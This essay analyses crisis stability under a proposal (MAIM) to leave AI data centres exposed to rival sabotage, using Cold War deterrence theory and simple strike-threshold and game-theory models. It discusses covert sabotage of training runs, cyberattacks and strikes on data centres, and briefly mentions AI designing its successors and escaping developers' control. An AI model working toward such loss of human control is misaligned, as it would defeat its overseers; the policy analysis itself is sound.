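# Crisis stability when AI sites are left open to attack by agreement

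## Surprise attack, crisis stability and exposed AI sites

Crisis stability exists when neither of two rivals gains by attacking first, even when both expect trouble. The idea comes from American nuclear strategy of the late 1950s, when bombers stood on known airfields and a first strike might have caught most of them on the ground. Strategists have recently applied it to AI. The most advanced AI systems come out of a fairly small number of very large computing sites, and a 2025 proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would have rival powers keep those sites open to attack, so that neither could race to build an AI that would let it dominate the other. An exposed site is an AI facility that its owner leaves open to damage, by agreement or as policy. The question is whether agreeing to such exposure would make two powers more careful in a crisis or quicker to attack.

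Nuclear strategists argued for years over a similar question and settled on the rule that a country may leave its cities exposed to attack but must never leave its retaliatory weapons exposed. The rule rests on the idea that a war nobody wants can start when each side fears the other will strike first.

### The householder and the burglar

The account comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), he asked whether two sensible opponents could frighten each other into a war. The RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, issued the paper, which became the ninth chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). The Carnegie Endowment (2013) credits that book with the first full theory of crisis stability.

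A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. Either may still fire because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack: each side's fear feeds the other's until one attacks to avoid being attacked. This can happen even if neither man wants a fight, as long as the one who shoots first is likely to be the one who survives.

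Schelling tried to show that fear of surprise attack compounds between two calculating players, so that a small danger on each side grows into a large one, but he could not derive this result. In his model, the risk either stays where it started or jumps to certainty. Each player has some chance of attacking when he ought not to, through irrationality or error, and both players know both chances. If one player's chance is high enough to justify the other attacking in self-defence, the other attacks, the first foresees this, and both attack at once. If neither chance is high enough, both players know that, and thinking about each other's fears adds no further risk.

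The spiral returns when the players don't calculate perfectly. The more frightened a nervous man is, the more likely he is to fire, and his visible nervousness frightens the other man. Governments can behave in much the same way even if nobody panics. Schelling imagined a cabinet whose members have different thresholds for war and whose votes depend partly on who is present. As the danger of being attacked rises, so does the chance that a majority will vote to attack.

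Schelling also derives the spiral from warning systems, and this version seems more useful here. A warning system can report an attacking plane as a seagull, or a seagull as an attacking plane. For a given level of spending, a government can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. When it grows more afraid of attack, it will usually act on weaker evidence. This makes it more dangerous to its rival, which then has reason to do the same. Each adjustment is reasonable, but both sides end up worse off. In the symmetrical version of the model, they would even do better by agreeing to have no warning systems. Without such an agreement, a country can benefit from paying to improve its enemy's alert system. Schelling compared this to partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault: if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

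A government watching a rival's AI programme could mistake commercial work for a bid for dominance, because a company training a better product and a state seeking dominance use much the same chips and buildings. Railways created a similar problem in 1914. In a passage from his later book *Arms and Influence*, reproduced on the blog Isegoria, Schelling observed that the steps a country took to get ready for war were also the steps by which it would launch one, and that its enemies saw them that way.

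### Preemptive and preventive attack

The householder who fires because he thinks the burglar is about to fire makes a preemptive attack. In a preventive attack, a government strikes now because it expects the other side to be stronger later, whether or not it believes the other side plans to attack soon. The AI literature confuses the two terms. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that introduced MAIM, refers to "preventive sabotage" of a rival's AI project in one place and describes such a project as open to "preemptive attack" in another.

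Most of the strikes that Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind would be preventive. The main worry is a capability dash, a fast push by one side towards AI that its rival fears would be decisive. A half-finished AI model harms no one, but the rival fears what it could do the following year. Hendrycks and colleagues expect some leaders to want to act while they still can, and they recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union for that reason.

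Preemptive and preventive motives call for different remedies. A government loses its motive for preemption once striking first gains it nothing, and the usual way to achieve this is a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. A secure second strike does less against a preventive motive. It helps considerably by making an attack more dangerous for the attacker, but it doesn't make waiting more attractive. Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND analyst, recognized this in the nuclear case. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), he wrote that deterrence is "a matter of comparative risks" and that a Soviet leadership facing disastrous defeat in a smaller war, or revolt among its satellites, might find a surprise attack the lesser risk.

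New Paradigms Forum's *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area* quotes a former American arms negotiator who distinguished crisis stability, the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first, from arms race stability, the absence of incentives to build up a nuclear force. A measure can help one and hurt the other. The plan to keep AI sites exposed is mainly meant to discourage racing, since governments have little reason to spend a fortune on racing ahead if a rival can wreck the effort. It could succeed at that and still leave both governments with a reason to strike early in a crisis.

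### Exposed people, safe weapons

In nuclear theory, exposed weapons create a reason to strike early. Schelling worked this out in "Surprise Attack and Disarmament", the tenth chapter of his book. He distinguished a balance in which *either* side can obliterate the other from one in which *both* can, no matter who goes first. A Western gunfight is the first kind. Either man can kill the other, but there is no assurance that both will die, so the faster draw has the advantage. If each man could count on living long enough to shoot back with a steady hand, neither would gain by hurrying. Wohlstetter used the same duel to describe a world in which each superpower could destroy the other's retaliatory force by striking first. He thought waiting would be extraordinarily risky in such a world.

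This implies that a country may leave its population exposed but must keep its retaliatory weapons safe, a rule most people find repellent at first. Schelling pointed out that Chicago cannot be hidden or buried, and that a defence with an even chance of saving it from a large bomb is discouraging. The same effort spent on bombers and missiles could guarantee that enough of them survive to make any attack ruinous for the attacker. On this view, a weapon that can hurt people but cannot damage the other side's striking force is "profoundly defensive", because its owner gains nothing by using it first.

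The exposed population serves as a hostage, something valuable left open to retaliation so that its owner has reason to behave. Schelling called the balance of terror a massive modern version of an old institution. Schelling (2005) noted in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first printed in 1960, that ancient despots who hated each other kept the peace by exchanging hostages and drinking wine from the same glass. This required no trust, and he suspected that pretending to trust would get in the way.

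Under this rule, a country should want its enemy's missile submarines to be as hard to find as its own, because an enemy who feels safe has less reason to strike first. More weapons can also be safer than fewer. In an example from Schelling, a country needs 100 surviving missiles to punish an attacker, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground. An attacker needs just over 200 missiles to cut a force of 200 below 100, but more than 2,400 to do the same to a force of 800. A country therefore has more to gain from cheating on an arms agreement when forces are small. Schelling rightly called the example too simplified to be a strong argument for arms races, but it shows that disarmament doesn't always bring stability.

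Wohlstetter showed how hard it is to meet the second half of the rule, at a time when many of his contemporaries assumed that a handful of hydrogen bombs would deter anyone. He considered ten bombers at ten separate, heavily sheltered bases and put the odds of one surviving the attack aimed at it at around one in a million. Spreading forces out helped less than people hoped because each base still held so much value. By his figures, a missile costing $16 million could destroy a bomber squadron that cost half a billion dollars over five years.

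He most strongly criticized the Thor and Jupiter missiles that the United States was about to station in Europe. They would stand close to the Soviet Union, apparently without bomb-resistant shelters, and they needed liquid oxygen that crews could not keep in the tanks for long. They would probably not survive an attack to retaliate, but they could do great damage if they were fired first, and the Soviets would be able to see both facts. He wrote that such a force would tend to provoke a general war. Morton Halperin, then an economics instructor at Harvard, made a similar point about bombers in a talk reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Necessity of First Strike Increases Threat of War, Halperin Asserts* (1961). He said that aircraft are vulnerable until they leave the ground, so both powers had to be able to fire quickly.

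In the same year, Schelling and Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* turned these arguments into a programme. It gave arms control three aims, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019): to avoid wars that neither side wants, to hold down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the violence if war comes anyway. These aims could call for more weapons or fewer, depending on the case. Schelling and Halperin conceded that "military collaboration with potential enemies is not a concept that comes naturally."

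The best-known product of this thinking is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nearly all defence against each other's missiles. A modest defence of cities could never stop a full-scale first strike, but it might well stop the few missiles that the victim could still fire back, so it favours whoever attacks first. The treaty let each side defend two small areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. According to Freedman, in *Strategic Arms Control*, it came to rank as the most important achievement of modern arms control because it addressed the original worry about crisis stability. Hendrycks and colleagues take it as their model for an understanding between rivals not to fortify AI sites. However, the treaty left cities open to attack and allowed some protection for missiles, so it is a good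 precedent for exposed AI sites only if those sites are more like cities than missiles.

### What a strike on a data centre destroys

The effect of an attack on AI sites depends on what is inside them. AI developers use the word "compute" for the chips, data centres and electric power they need to make and run AI. They make a model through a training run, in which thousands of chips adjust an enormous set of numbers, often for weeks or months, until the model performs well. The finished numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file that its owner can copy and run elsewhere.

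A strike can wreck the chips, the building, and the power and cooling equipment, ending any training run there. It cannot destroy a copy of the weights in another city, the software or, unless the staff are in the building, their accumulated knowledge. Developers also save the half-trained model at intervals in case of a breakdown, so if a recent copy is stored elsewhere, the strike destroys only the work done since that copy was saved. A strike therefore mostly delays the project. The rebuilding time, or how long the project needs to return to where it was, could be short for an owner with spare chips at another site and very long for one without.

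The value of the target also depends on timing. A strike before a training run finishes may delay the new model or, with luck, stop it. Once the run is over, the weights may already be in several places, in which case an attacker can only reduce the number of chips available to run the model. That could still be worthwhile, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend on the quantity of AI chips as well as the quality of the models. But a government that fears the model itself would need to strike before the run finishes, and it may not know when that will be.

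An AI site, like a city, is large, expensive and hard to hide, and it launches no weapons. Destroying a rival's site does not by itself protect one's own, which the rival can still hit with missiles or cyberattacks based elsewhere. On that reading, self-protection gives neither side a reason to strike first, and the exposed sites can serve as hostages that deter attack. But a site may be about to produce something that threatens the other side's secure second strike. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI that could reveal the position of nuclear submarines, pinpoint mobile missile launchers or make a missile defence good enough to block retaliation. An exposed site on the verge of any of these would share the defect Wohlstetter found in the Thor and Jupiter missiles, which were dangerous to leave alone and easy to destroy. Whether an AI site is more like a city or an open missile silo may therefore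 depend on whether a rival believes it is weeks from finishing a decisive training run.

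## When a cheap strike becomes worth making

A government that believes its rival is close to a decisive training run still has to decide whether an attack is worth making. The attack might fail, and the rival could rebuild and would probably retaliate. A simple model shows how much these risks matter. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

### The case for a preventive strike

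Let q be the chance that the rival's project proves decisive, and V the loss to the other state if it does. Let s be the chance that a strike works. A successful strike mostly buys time, so let d be the share of the loss that the delay averts, perhaps because the attacker catches up in the meantime. C is the cost of attacking, including retaliation. The state gains from striking if

q × s × d × V > C

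Suppose V is 100. A strike on an exposed site works nine times in ten (s = 0.9) and, if it works, averts half the loss (d = 0.5). The state loses 1 by carrying out the strike and 20 to retaliation, so C is 21. If the state puts q at 0.3, the expected benefit is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 13.5, and it waits. If it puts q at 0.6, the benefit is 27, and it strikes. The threshold for q is 21 ÷ 45, or about 0.47.

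| Case | s | d | C | Benefit if q = 1 | Strike pays when q is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed site | 0.9 | 0.5 | 21 | 45 | above 0.47 |
| Exposed site, no retaliation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 45 | above 0.02 |
| Hardened site | 0.2 | 0.5 | 25 | 10 | never high enough |
| Exposed site, quick rebuilding | 0.9 | 0.2 | 21 | 18 | never high enough |

Almost all of the attacker's restraint comes from the threat of retaliation. Without that threat, a 3 percent chance that the rival's project is decisive would justify a strike. An attacker that expects to escape blame, or to face only a protest, is in nearly the same position.

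Hardening the site and rebuilding quickly both remove the reason to strike at any q up to 1, but quick rebuilding does so only narrowly. If V rose from 100 to 120, a state certain that the project was decisive would attack despite the quick rebuilding. The hardened site would stay safe until V passed 250. Leaders who expect defeat in AI to end their country's independence might put V far higher. At V = 1,000, the threshold is about 0.05 for the exposed site, 0.12 with quick rebuilding and 0.25 for the hardened site. The quick-rebuilding figures assume that a project could recover fast enough to bring d down to 0.2, which real projects may or may not be able to do.

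Hardening can also change the kind of attack a rival considers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against Racing to AGI*, point out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest only on the threat of ballistic attack, which they think dangerously unstable. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the mental work humans do.) Suppose that in the model a missile attack still works nine times in ten but raises the total cost to 40. The threshold then rises to 0.89, so strikes become rarer, but any that happen are much more likely to start a large war.

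In the nuclear version of this calculation, given in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the attacker suffers the damage of war, D, only if its first strike fails to disarm the enemy. With s again for the chance of success and I for the cost of attacking, a first strike is worth making if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − s) × D) ÷ s. If I is 1 and D is 20, the prize has to exceed about 3 when s is 0.9, and 85 when s is 0.2. Making the weapons hard to destroy therefore prevents the attack. The rival's weapons are not at its AI site, so when the target is an AI site, C includes the 20 for retaliation however high s is.

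The same paper assumes that a state that controls AGI would dominate its rival in every domain, leaving the rival no credible second strike. The threat of retaliation can deter an attack on the project, but on this assumption, no threat can deter that state from using AGI once the project succeeds.

### Getting q wrong

A government acts on its estimate of q. Suppose q is really 0.3 but its analysts put it at 0.6. The government expects to gain 27 and lose 21, so it attacks. The true expected gain was only 13.5, so it has started a war with an expected net loss to itself of 7.5, not counting the harm to the rival. If the analysts make the opposite mistake and put a true 0.6 at 0.3, the government doesn't attack and forgoes an expected net gain of 6. With these numbers the two errors are about equally bad for the government, so it has no strong selfish reason to lean towards caution.

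Estimates that are right on average can still lead to a mistaken attack. Suppose the true chance stays at 0.3 and analysts are equally likely to report 0.1 or 0.5. Their reports average 0.3, but the government attacks whenever they report 0.5. Frequent reassessment can increase the risk, because the government cannot take back a strike if the next month's estimate is lower. If each monthly assessment had a 5 percent chance of wrongly crossing the threshold, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false crossing in two years would be about 71 percent. Real analysts tend to repeat their errors, which should lower that figure.

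A government's q might be too high or too low. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, distinguishes whether an American artificial superintelligence (ASI) would disempower China from whether China believes it would. IAPS expects Chinese intelligence to follow American projects closely, so China's belief should be fairly accurate. But it also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will scale up to superintelligence. A sceptical government has a low q and doesn't strike. If it changes its mind late, though, it could go from indifference to alarm within weeks, with little time to check its new belief.

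Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash devote *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to a framework of variables that make states more or less likely to attack an AGI project. RAND's summary of its research, *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, holds that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or near the danger is. The five-letter model can represent both effects. Uncertainty makes estimates of q vary more, so more of them cross the threshold. But leaders who are unsure whether a strike would help might also lower their estimates of s and d, which raises the threshold.

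This creates a problem for people who advise governments. Discussing the RAND research in his newsletter, Import AI (2025), Jack Clark asked whether it is better to brief policymakers thoroughly on how powerful AI may become, or to keep fairly quiet and hope that AI brings stability when it arrives. Officials who learn to take AI seriously will raise both q and V. Clark thought the case for informing them was intuitive but not ironclad. Keeping them ignorant looks worse, partly because they might learn late and from a poor source.

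In a paper included in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps instead thinks that the ambiguity of the period before AGI makes miscalculation more likely, and that faster development could therefore make the rivalry more stable. Better knowledge would prevent a strike that a government mistakenly launches when the true q is 0.3, but not one launched when the true q is 0.6 and the government attacks because it has read the situation correctly. Faster development also raises q along the way, so her remedy seems to work only if q turns out to be too low to justify a strike.

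### When each side fears the other's strike

So far the attacker has had only a preventive motive. It may also fear that the rival is about to strike first. Let π be the chance of that, L the loss from the rival's blow, and a the share of the blow that striking first would forestall. The state now gains from striking if

q × s × d × V + π × a × L > C

If π = 0.4, a = 0.5 and L = 40, the new term adds 8. At q = 0.3, this raises the total benefit from 13.5 to 21.5, just over the cost of 21, so a state that would have waited attacks. It still thinks that the rival's project will probably fail and that the rival probably won't strike, but the two risks together are enough to make it attack, though neither would be alone.

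If a is zero, the term adds nothing, however frightened the state is. This is true when the AI site serves as a hostage, because wrecking it does not weaken the rival's blow. But a could rise above zero if the rival's armed forces came to depend on the data centre, for instance to run a large cyberattack. It would rise much further if the state attacked missile bases at the same time as the AI site, and the two sides would then face the ordinary nuclear problem again.

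Setting a to zero may also overstate the case for exposure. The model counts the full loss of 20 from retaliation even when the rival was going to attack anyway. Suppose the government thinks the rival's retaliation would replace the attack it was already planning. The government would then count retaliation as an extra loss only if the rival would not otherwise have attacked. At π = 0.4, the expected extra loss falls from 20 to 12, and C falls from 21 to 13. The benefit of attacking at q = 0.3 is 13.5, so the state attacks when a is zero.

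Schelling's (1980) version has a similar condition for peace. He gives each player 1 if nobody attacks, h for a successful surprise attack, minus h for suffering one, and 0 if both attack at once. If the other player attacks with probability P, waiting is worth (1 − P) − P × h and attacking is worth (1 − P) × h, so waiting is better as long as P is less than 1 − h. Each player can tolerate up to a 50% chance that the other will attack if a successful surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, but only a 10% chance if it is worth nine tenths as much.

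Schelling then supposes that an attempt at surprise succeeds only with probability Q. The condition becomes P < 1 − Q × h, so a player who is worse at surprise can tolerate more danger from the other side. With h at 0.9, cutting Q from 1 to 0.5 raises the tolerable danger from 0.1 to 0.55. A country may therefore do better by visibly reducing its own capacity for surprise, even at its own expense.

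He also gives a general rule that a player should wait as long as the odds of an attack by the other side are lower than the loss from attacking wrongly divided by the loss from waiting wrongly. In the AI example at q = 0.3, a state that attacks when no attack was coming loses 21 − 13.5 = 7.5, and a state that waits when an attack is coming forgoes 13.5 + 20 − 21 = 12.5. The critical odds are therefore 7.5 to 12.5, which makes the critical π 0.375, slightly below the state's estimate of 0.4.

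Each side's readiness raises the other's π. Suppose two governments are in this position and each begins by putting the chance of attack at 0.2. Each puts its forces on alert to a degree that matches its estimate. The other sees this and revises its own estimate to 0.2 plus half of its rival's latest estimate. The estimates rise from 0.2 to 0.3, then 0.35, 0.375 and 0.3875, and would eventually settle at 0.4. They pass the critical value on the fourth adjustment, even though neither AI project has changed and neither government ever wanted to attack.

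The outcome depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other's fear. If each government had added four tenths of the other's fear instead of half, the estimates would have settled at about 0.33 and both would have waited. If each had added all of it, the estimates would have risen until attack seemed certain. Schelling called this compounding a "multiplier" effect, and here it operates through the alerts.

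The spiral depends on short-sightedness. In the simplest form of Schelling's warning-system model, each player responds to the other's current state of alert without foreseeing that its response will alarm the other. A government that foresaw this might keep its forces quiet. Schelling also notes that a rival on high alert, though more dangerous, is harder to surprise, which can reduce the temptation to attack it. That restraint may be weak in an AI crisis, because data centres, unlike aircraft and ships, cannot leave when the alarm sounds.

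A long crisis does not protect against an early strike. In Schelling's model, players take turns, and each turn carries a small chance of an irrational attack, so the danger accumulates. If the total risk over all the turns is high enough to justify attacking in self-defence, the player who moves first attacks immediately. A state that expects many months of tension before its rival's training run ends could reason the same way and strike early.

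### Why a racer might stop short

The strike threshold gives the rival a reason to attack, but it also gives the racing state a reason to hold back. If a state's site is exposed and it knows its rival will strike once q passes 0.47, it may keep its project at 0.45. It then avoids the strike and can still sell AI products, do science and improve its armed forces. A state with a hardened site has no such reason to stop and can push q to 1, while its rival can do little except race too. Proponents of MAIM make this argument in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, saying that states which expect sabotage may give up the pursuit of unilateral power altogether.

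Some proposals would create this condition deliberately. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes and recommends a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. As part of the plan, the powers enter "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction".

Whether the racer will stop is less clear. Suppose that what one side loses the other gains, so that decisive AI is worth 100 to the racer. Stopping at a 0.45 chance of success gives it an expected 45. If it continues until success would be certain without interference, the rival strikes, and the strike averts on average 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 percent of the rival's loss. The racer is left with an expected 55, minus its losses from the wrecked site and the fighting. It stops only if those losses exceed 10. That seems likely, given how much large AI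 sites cost, but the threat of delay alone would not stop it. A racer that can rebuild quickly has even less to fear from provoking a strike.

The racer also has to know which actions would trigger sabotage. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), deterrence by sabotage would need red lines that each side can monitor and has clearly communicated, such as a ban on training a model above some level of cyber ability. It would also need a rival with both the means and the will to enforce them. The paper describes an odd security requirement as well: AI projects must be secure enough to keep their models away from terrorists and criminals, yet open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them.

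Three of the quantities that set the threshold (V, d and C) depend on the rival's judgement, and the rival has reasons to misstate them. It can make the racer stop sooner by exaggerating its fear, but a racer that suspects exaggeration will keep going to find out where the real threshold is. Progress in AI may also come in jumps, so that a project at 0.3 reaches 0.6 after one good result, giving its owner no chance to stop at 0.45. Exposure works best when progress is slow, both sides can see it and each has honestly told the other what it would not tolerate, but two governments already in a crisis will struggle to meet these conditions.

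### Two RAND models of the race

RAND has published two formal models of the contest between the United States and China over AGI, and they differ on what the two countries would be tempted to do.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) does not model strikes. Its two countries are identical, have the same information and choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. Exactly one country will develop AGI, for a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing it. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger of misuse, loss of control over the AI and conflict between great powers.

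The result depends on whether the expected gain from accelerating alone, (0.5 − x) × (A − B), exceeds c. Take A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, again as an illustration. The expected gain is then 0.2 × 80 = 16 before subtracting the danger. The payoffs for dangers of 10 and 25 are as follows.

| Choice | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| Accelerate alone | 66 | 51 |
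| Keep to baseline alone | 34 | 19 |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 35 each |

When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 instead of 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 25, a country that expects the other to hold back does better by holding back too. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither country gains by changing course alone. Mutual acceleration is also still an equilibrium, because once one country accelerates, both face the danger, and the other only gives up its chance of winning by holding back. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the other is less than 36 percent likely to accelerate. The general limit is 1 − (gain from accelerating alone)/c, which has the same form as Schelling's 1 − h.

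Other writers think the world is closer to the case with the larger danger. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They conclude that the powers face a trust dilemma, in which each would cooperate if it were confident that the other would. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, similarly argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for the United States and China.

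Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. With probability p it doesn't arrive in a given round, and both countries collect interim returns from ordinary AI. Restraint holds if the interim return from mutual restraint exceeds the return from accelerating alone by more than (1 − p) ÷ p times the net gain from winning the race by acceleration. That net gain is 6 in the example with c at 10, so the difference in interim returns must exceed about 0.7 if AGI has a one in ten chance of arriving each round, and 6 if the chance is one in two. The model keeps p fixed, but the comparison suggests that restraint which was easy to sustain for years could break down when a breakthrough seems near.

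Countries that remember past behaviour can do somewhat better. Under one strategy, both keep to the baseline until one cheats, and then both accelerate permanently. If AGI is far enough off, this sustains cooperation as long as mutual restraint brings better interim returns than mutual acceleration. It requires each country to be able to detect cheating, and Abraham and colleagues put most of their policy emphasis on ways to verify what the other side is doing.

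The only punishment in their model is more racing. A threat of sabotage could be added simply. If a strike would cancel the accelerating country's head start, x rises towards a half, the gain from accelerating alone falls towards zero, and even a small c makes mutual restraint an equilibrium. This is the argument for exposed sites in their notation, and it assumes that the strike is certain, does the striker no harm it cares about and provokes no wider war.

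*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes sabotage from the start, with less encouraging results. It begins with a single-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. This is a serious problem for MAIM, which relies on each side holding sabotage in reserve. If sabotage is the better choice whatever the other side does, a state will carry it out without waiting for a capability dash. In the strike model, this is equivalent to a cost so low, like the 1 for an attack without retaliation, that almost any q makes a strike worthwhile.

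Root then adds, in turn, "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and preemptive strikes. He finds that each strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, the prospect of future rounds can support restraint. The strategies differ, so the effect of repetition may also differ. A country that has lost a race can try again in the next round, but one that has lost its data centres may have little to gain by waiting.

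In both models, cooperation is possible when the shared danger is large enough. In Root's final version, the accumulating risks of misuse, proliferation and AI that pursues the wrong goals could create conditions for an agreement on nonproliferation. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a larger c turns the prisoner's dilemma into a problem of trust. But the same danger would also give a state more reason to strike, because a rival's reckless project would hurt it even if the rival gained nothing. If the shared danger adds 25 to V, the threshold for striking the exposed site falls from 0.47 to 0.37.

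## The 2025 proposal to keep AI sites exposed: hostage or first-strike target

MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that great powers will threaten to sabotage any rival project that seems about to produce a dominating AI, whether or not anyone plans for it. They recommend that governments make this threat orderly by explaining it to one another and leaving large AI sites open to attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney complain that Hendrycks and colleagues blur the two. A state that expects sabotage could still decide to protect its sites.

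### The ladder and the open sites

The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, a series of steps from mild to severe. The first step is espionage, through which a government learns how far its rival has got. The second is covert sabotage, which might make a training run fail for no obvious reason, and the third is open cyberattack. The fourth is physical attacks on data centres, and the last is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives two reasons to escalate slowly. The rival gets several chances to back down, and an attacker that doubts whether mild measures will work can try them before turning to harsher ones.

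Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to discuss the escalation ladder in advance, so that neither mistakes an attack on a training run for the start of a general war. They would also put large data centres far from cities, which they call city avoidance, after the nuclear powers' practice of placing missile silos away from large populations. Finally, they want governments to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections of each other's data centres, so that nobody has to decide whether to attack based only on spies' reports.

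The sites are already vulnerable. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety point out that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips has a few fragile links. Fixing all this would take years and slow down any state that tried.

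Hendrycks and Khoja would leave the sites vulnerable mainly because a rival could take fortification as a drastic escalation. A state that buries its data centres may only want to protect an investment, but it would do the same if it planned a capability dash. Open sites also make a bid for dominance less promising, since a rival can see it and stop it. And as long as cyberattacks work, a frightened government can try them before missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect the arrangement to last, but they hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify.

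The 2025 proposal is meant above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement and design their own successors. According to the proposal, this could turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival could close, and an American promise to use such an AI peacefully would not reassure Russia. Even allies would have reason to worry, because a developer that hands its research over to AI might lose control of the result.

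### Three exchanges

Whether leaving sites exposed deters an attack depends on what each side has left after both have attacked. In a simple example, a state loses one point for every point its own AI sector loses and gains half a point for every point its rival's sector loses, where the half reflects how dangerous it considers the rival's AI. An attack destroys 90 percent of the other side's sector, and the victim then does the same to the attacker.

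Suppose each state's AI sector is worth 100 points. One state strikes and the other retaliates. Each loses 90 points, counts the rival's loss as a gain of 45, and ends up 45 points worse off. The attacker does no better than the victim, so neither state has a reason to strike first. The sites serve as hostages, much as cities did in the nuclear balance.

This result requires that the victim can still retaliate with missiles or cyber units that do not depend on the ruined data centres. Nuclear weapons provide further protection if AI cannot neutralize them. The political scientist James Fearon thinks it cannot, because the owner of a nuclear force can use decoys, move weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off any network, and because an attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. He writes in the Perry World House collection that new ways of harming a country from afar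 would only "add to the condition of mutual hostages that already exists."

If the data centres also run each country's cyber forces or missile defences, the side that is hit first can destroy only 30 points of the attacker's sector in return. The attacker loses 30 points and counts 45 as gained, so it ends up 15 ahead, while the victim ends up 75 behind. For both countries, striking first is therefore 90 points better than striking second. This is dangerous even if neither wants a war, because each knows how much the other would gain by striking first.

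*AI Sovereignty* (2026) considers attacks on data centres that train and run military AI plausible as armed forces build AI agents into their operations, and it compares these data centres with the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. A state that wants its data centres to serve as hostages should therefore avoid making its retaliatory forces depend on them, or at least keep a working duplicate of the systems those forces need elsewhere. It would also have to convince its rival that it had done so, which may be harder because commercial and military programs can run on the same chips.

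Holding AI sites hostage can also fail to deter an attack even when every retaliatory weapon survives. Suppose the leading country's AI sector is worth 100 points and the trailing country's is worth 30. If the trailing country strikes, it destroys 90 points and loses 27 to the reply. It counts the leader's loss as a gain of 45, so it comes out 18 ahead. Karl Mueller of RAND, also in the Perry World House collection, compares this to trading a rook for the opponent's queen, and thinks a state that is losing the race might be quite willing to make that trade.

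| Exchange | Attacker loses | Victim loses | Net for attacker | Net for victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sectors, full reply | 90 | 90 | −45 | −45 |
| Equal sectors, weakened reply | 30 | 90 | +15 | −75 |
| Smaller sector attacks larger | 27 | 90 | +18 | −76.5 |
| Larger sector attacks smaller | 90 | 27 | −76.5 | +18 |

If the rival retaliates in full, a state still gains from the exchange whenever the weight it puts on the rival's losses exceeds the ratio of its own AI sector's size to the rival's. Here the weight is 0.5 and the ratio is 0.3, so it gains. A country with almost no AI sector would gain at nearly any weight. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

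To deter the weaker country in this example, the leader has to threaten something worth more than 18 points beyond the weaker country's AI sector. Mueller makes the same general point, that threatening tit-for-tat damage to AI would probably not be enough. But if the leader's threat is heavy enough to stop the strike, the leader can continue its capability dash. Retaliation can then calm a crisis by making the race safer to run, which is a problem for MAIM because it relies on the race being dangerous. A defender of MAIM, commenting beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, calls deterring the strike in this way "effective hardening" and concedes that it is plausible, though destabilizing.

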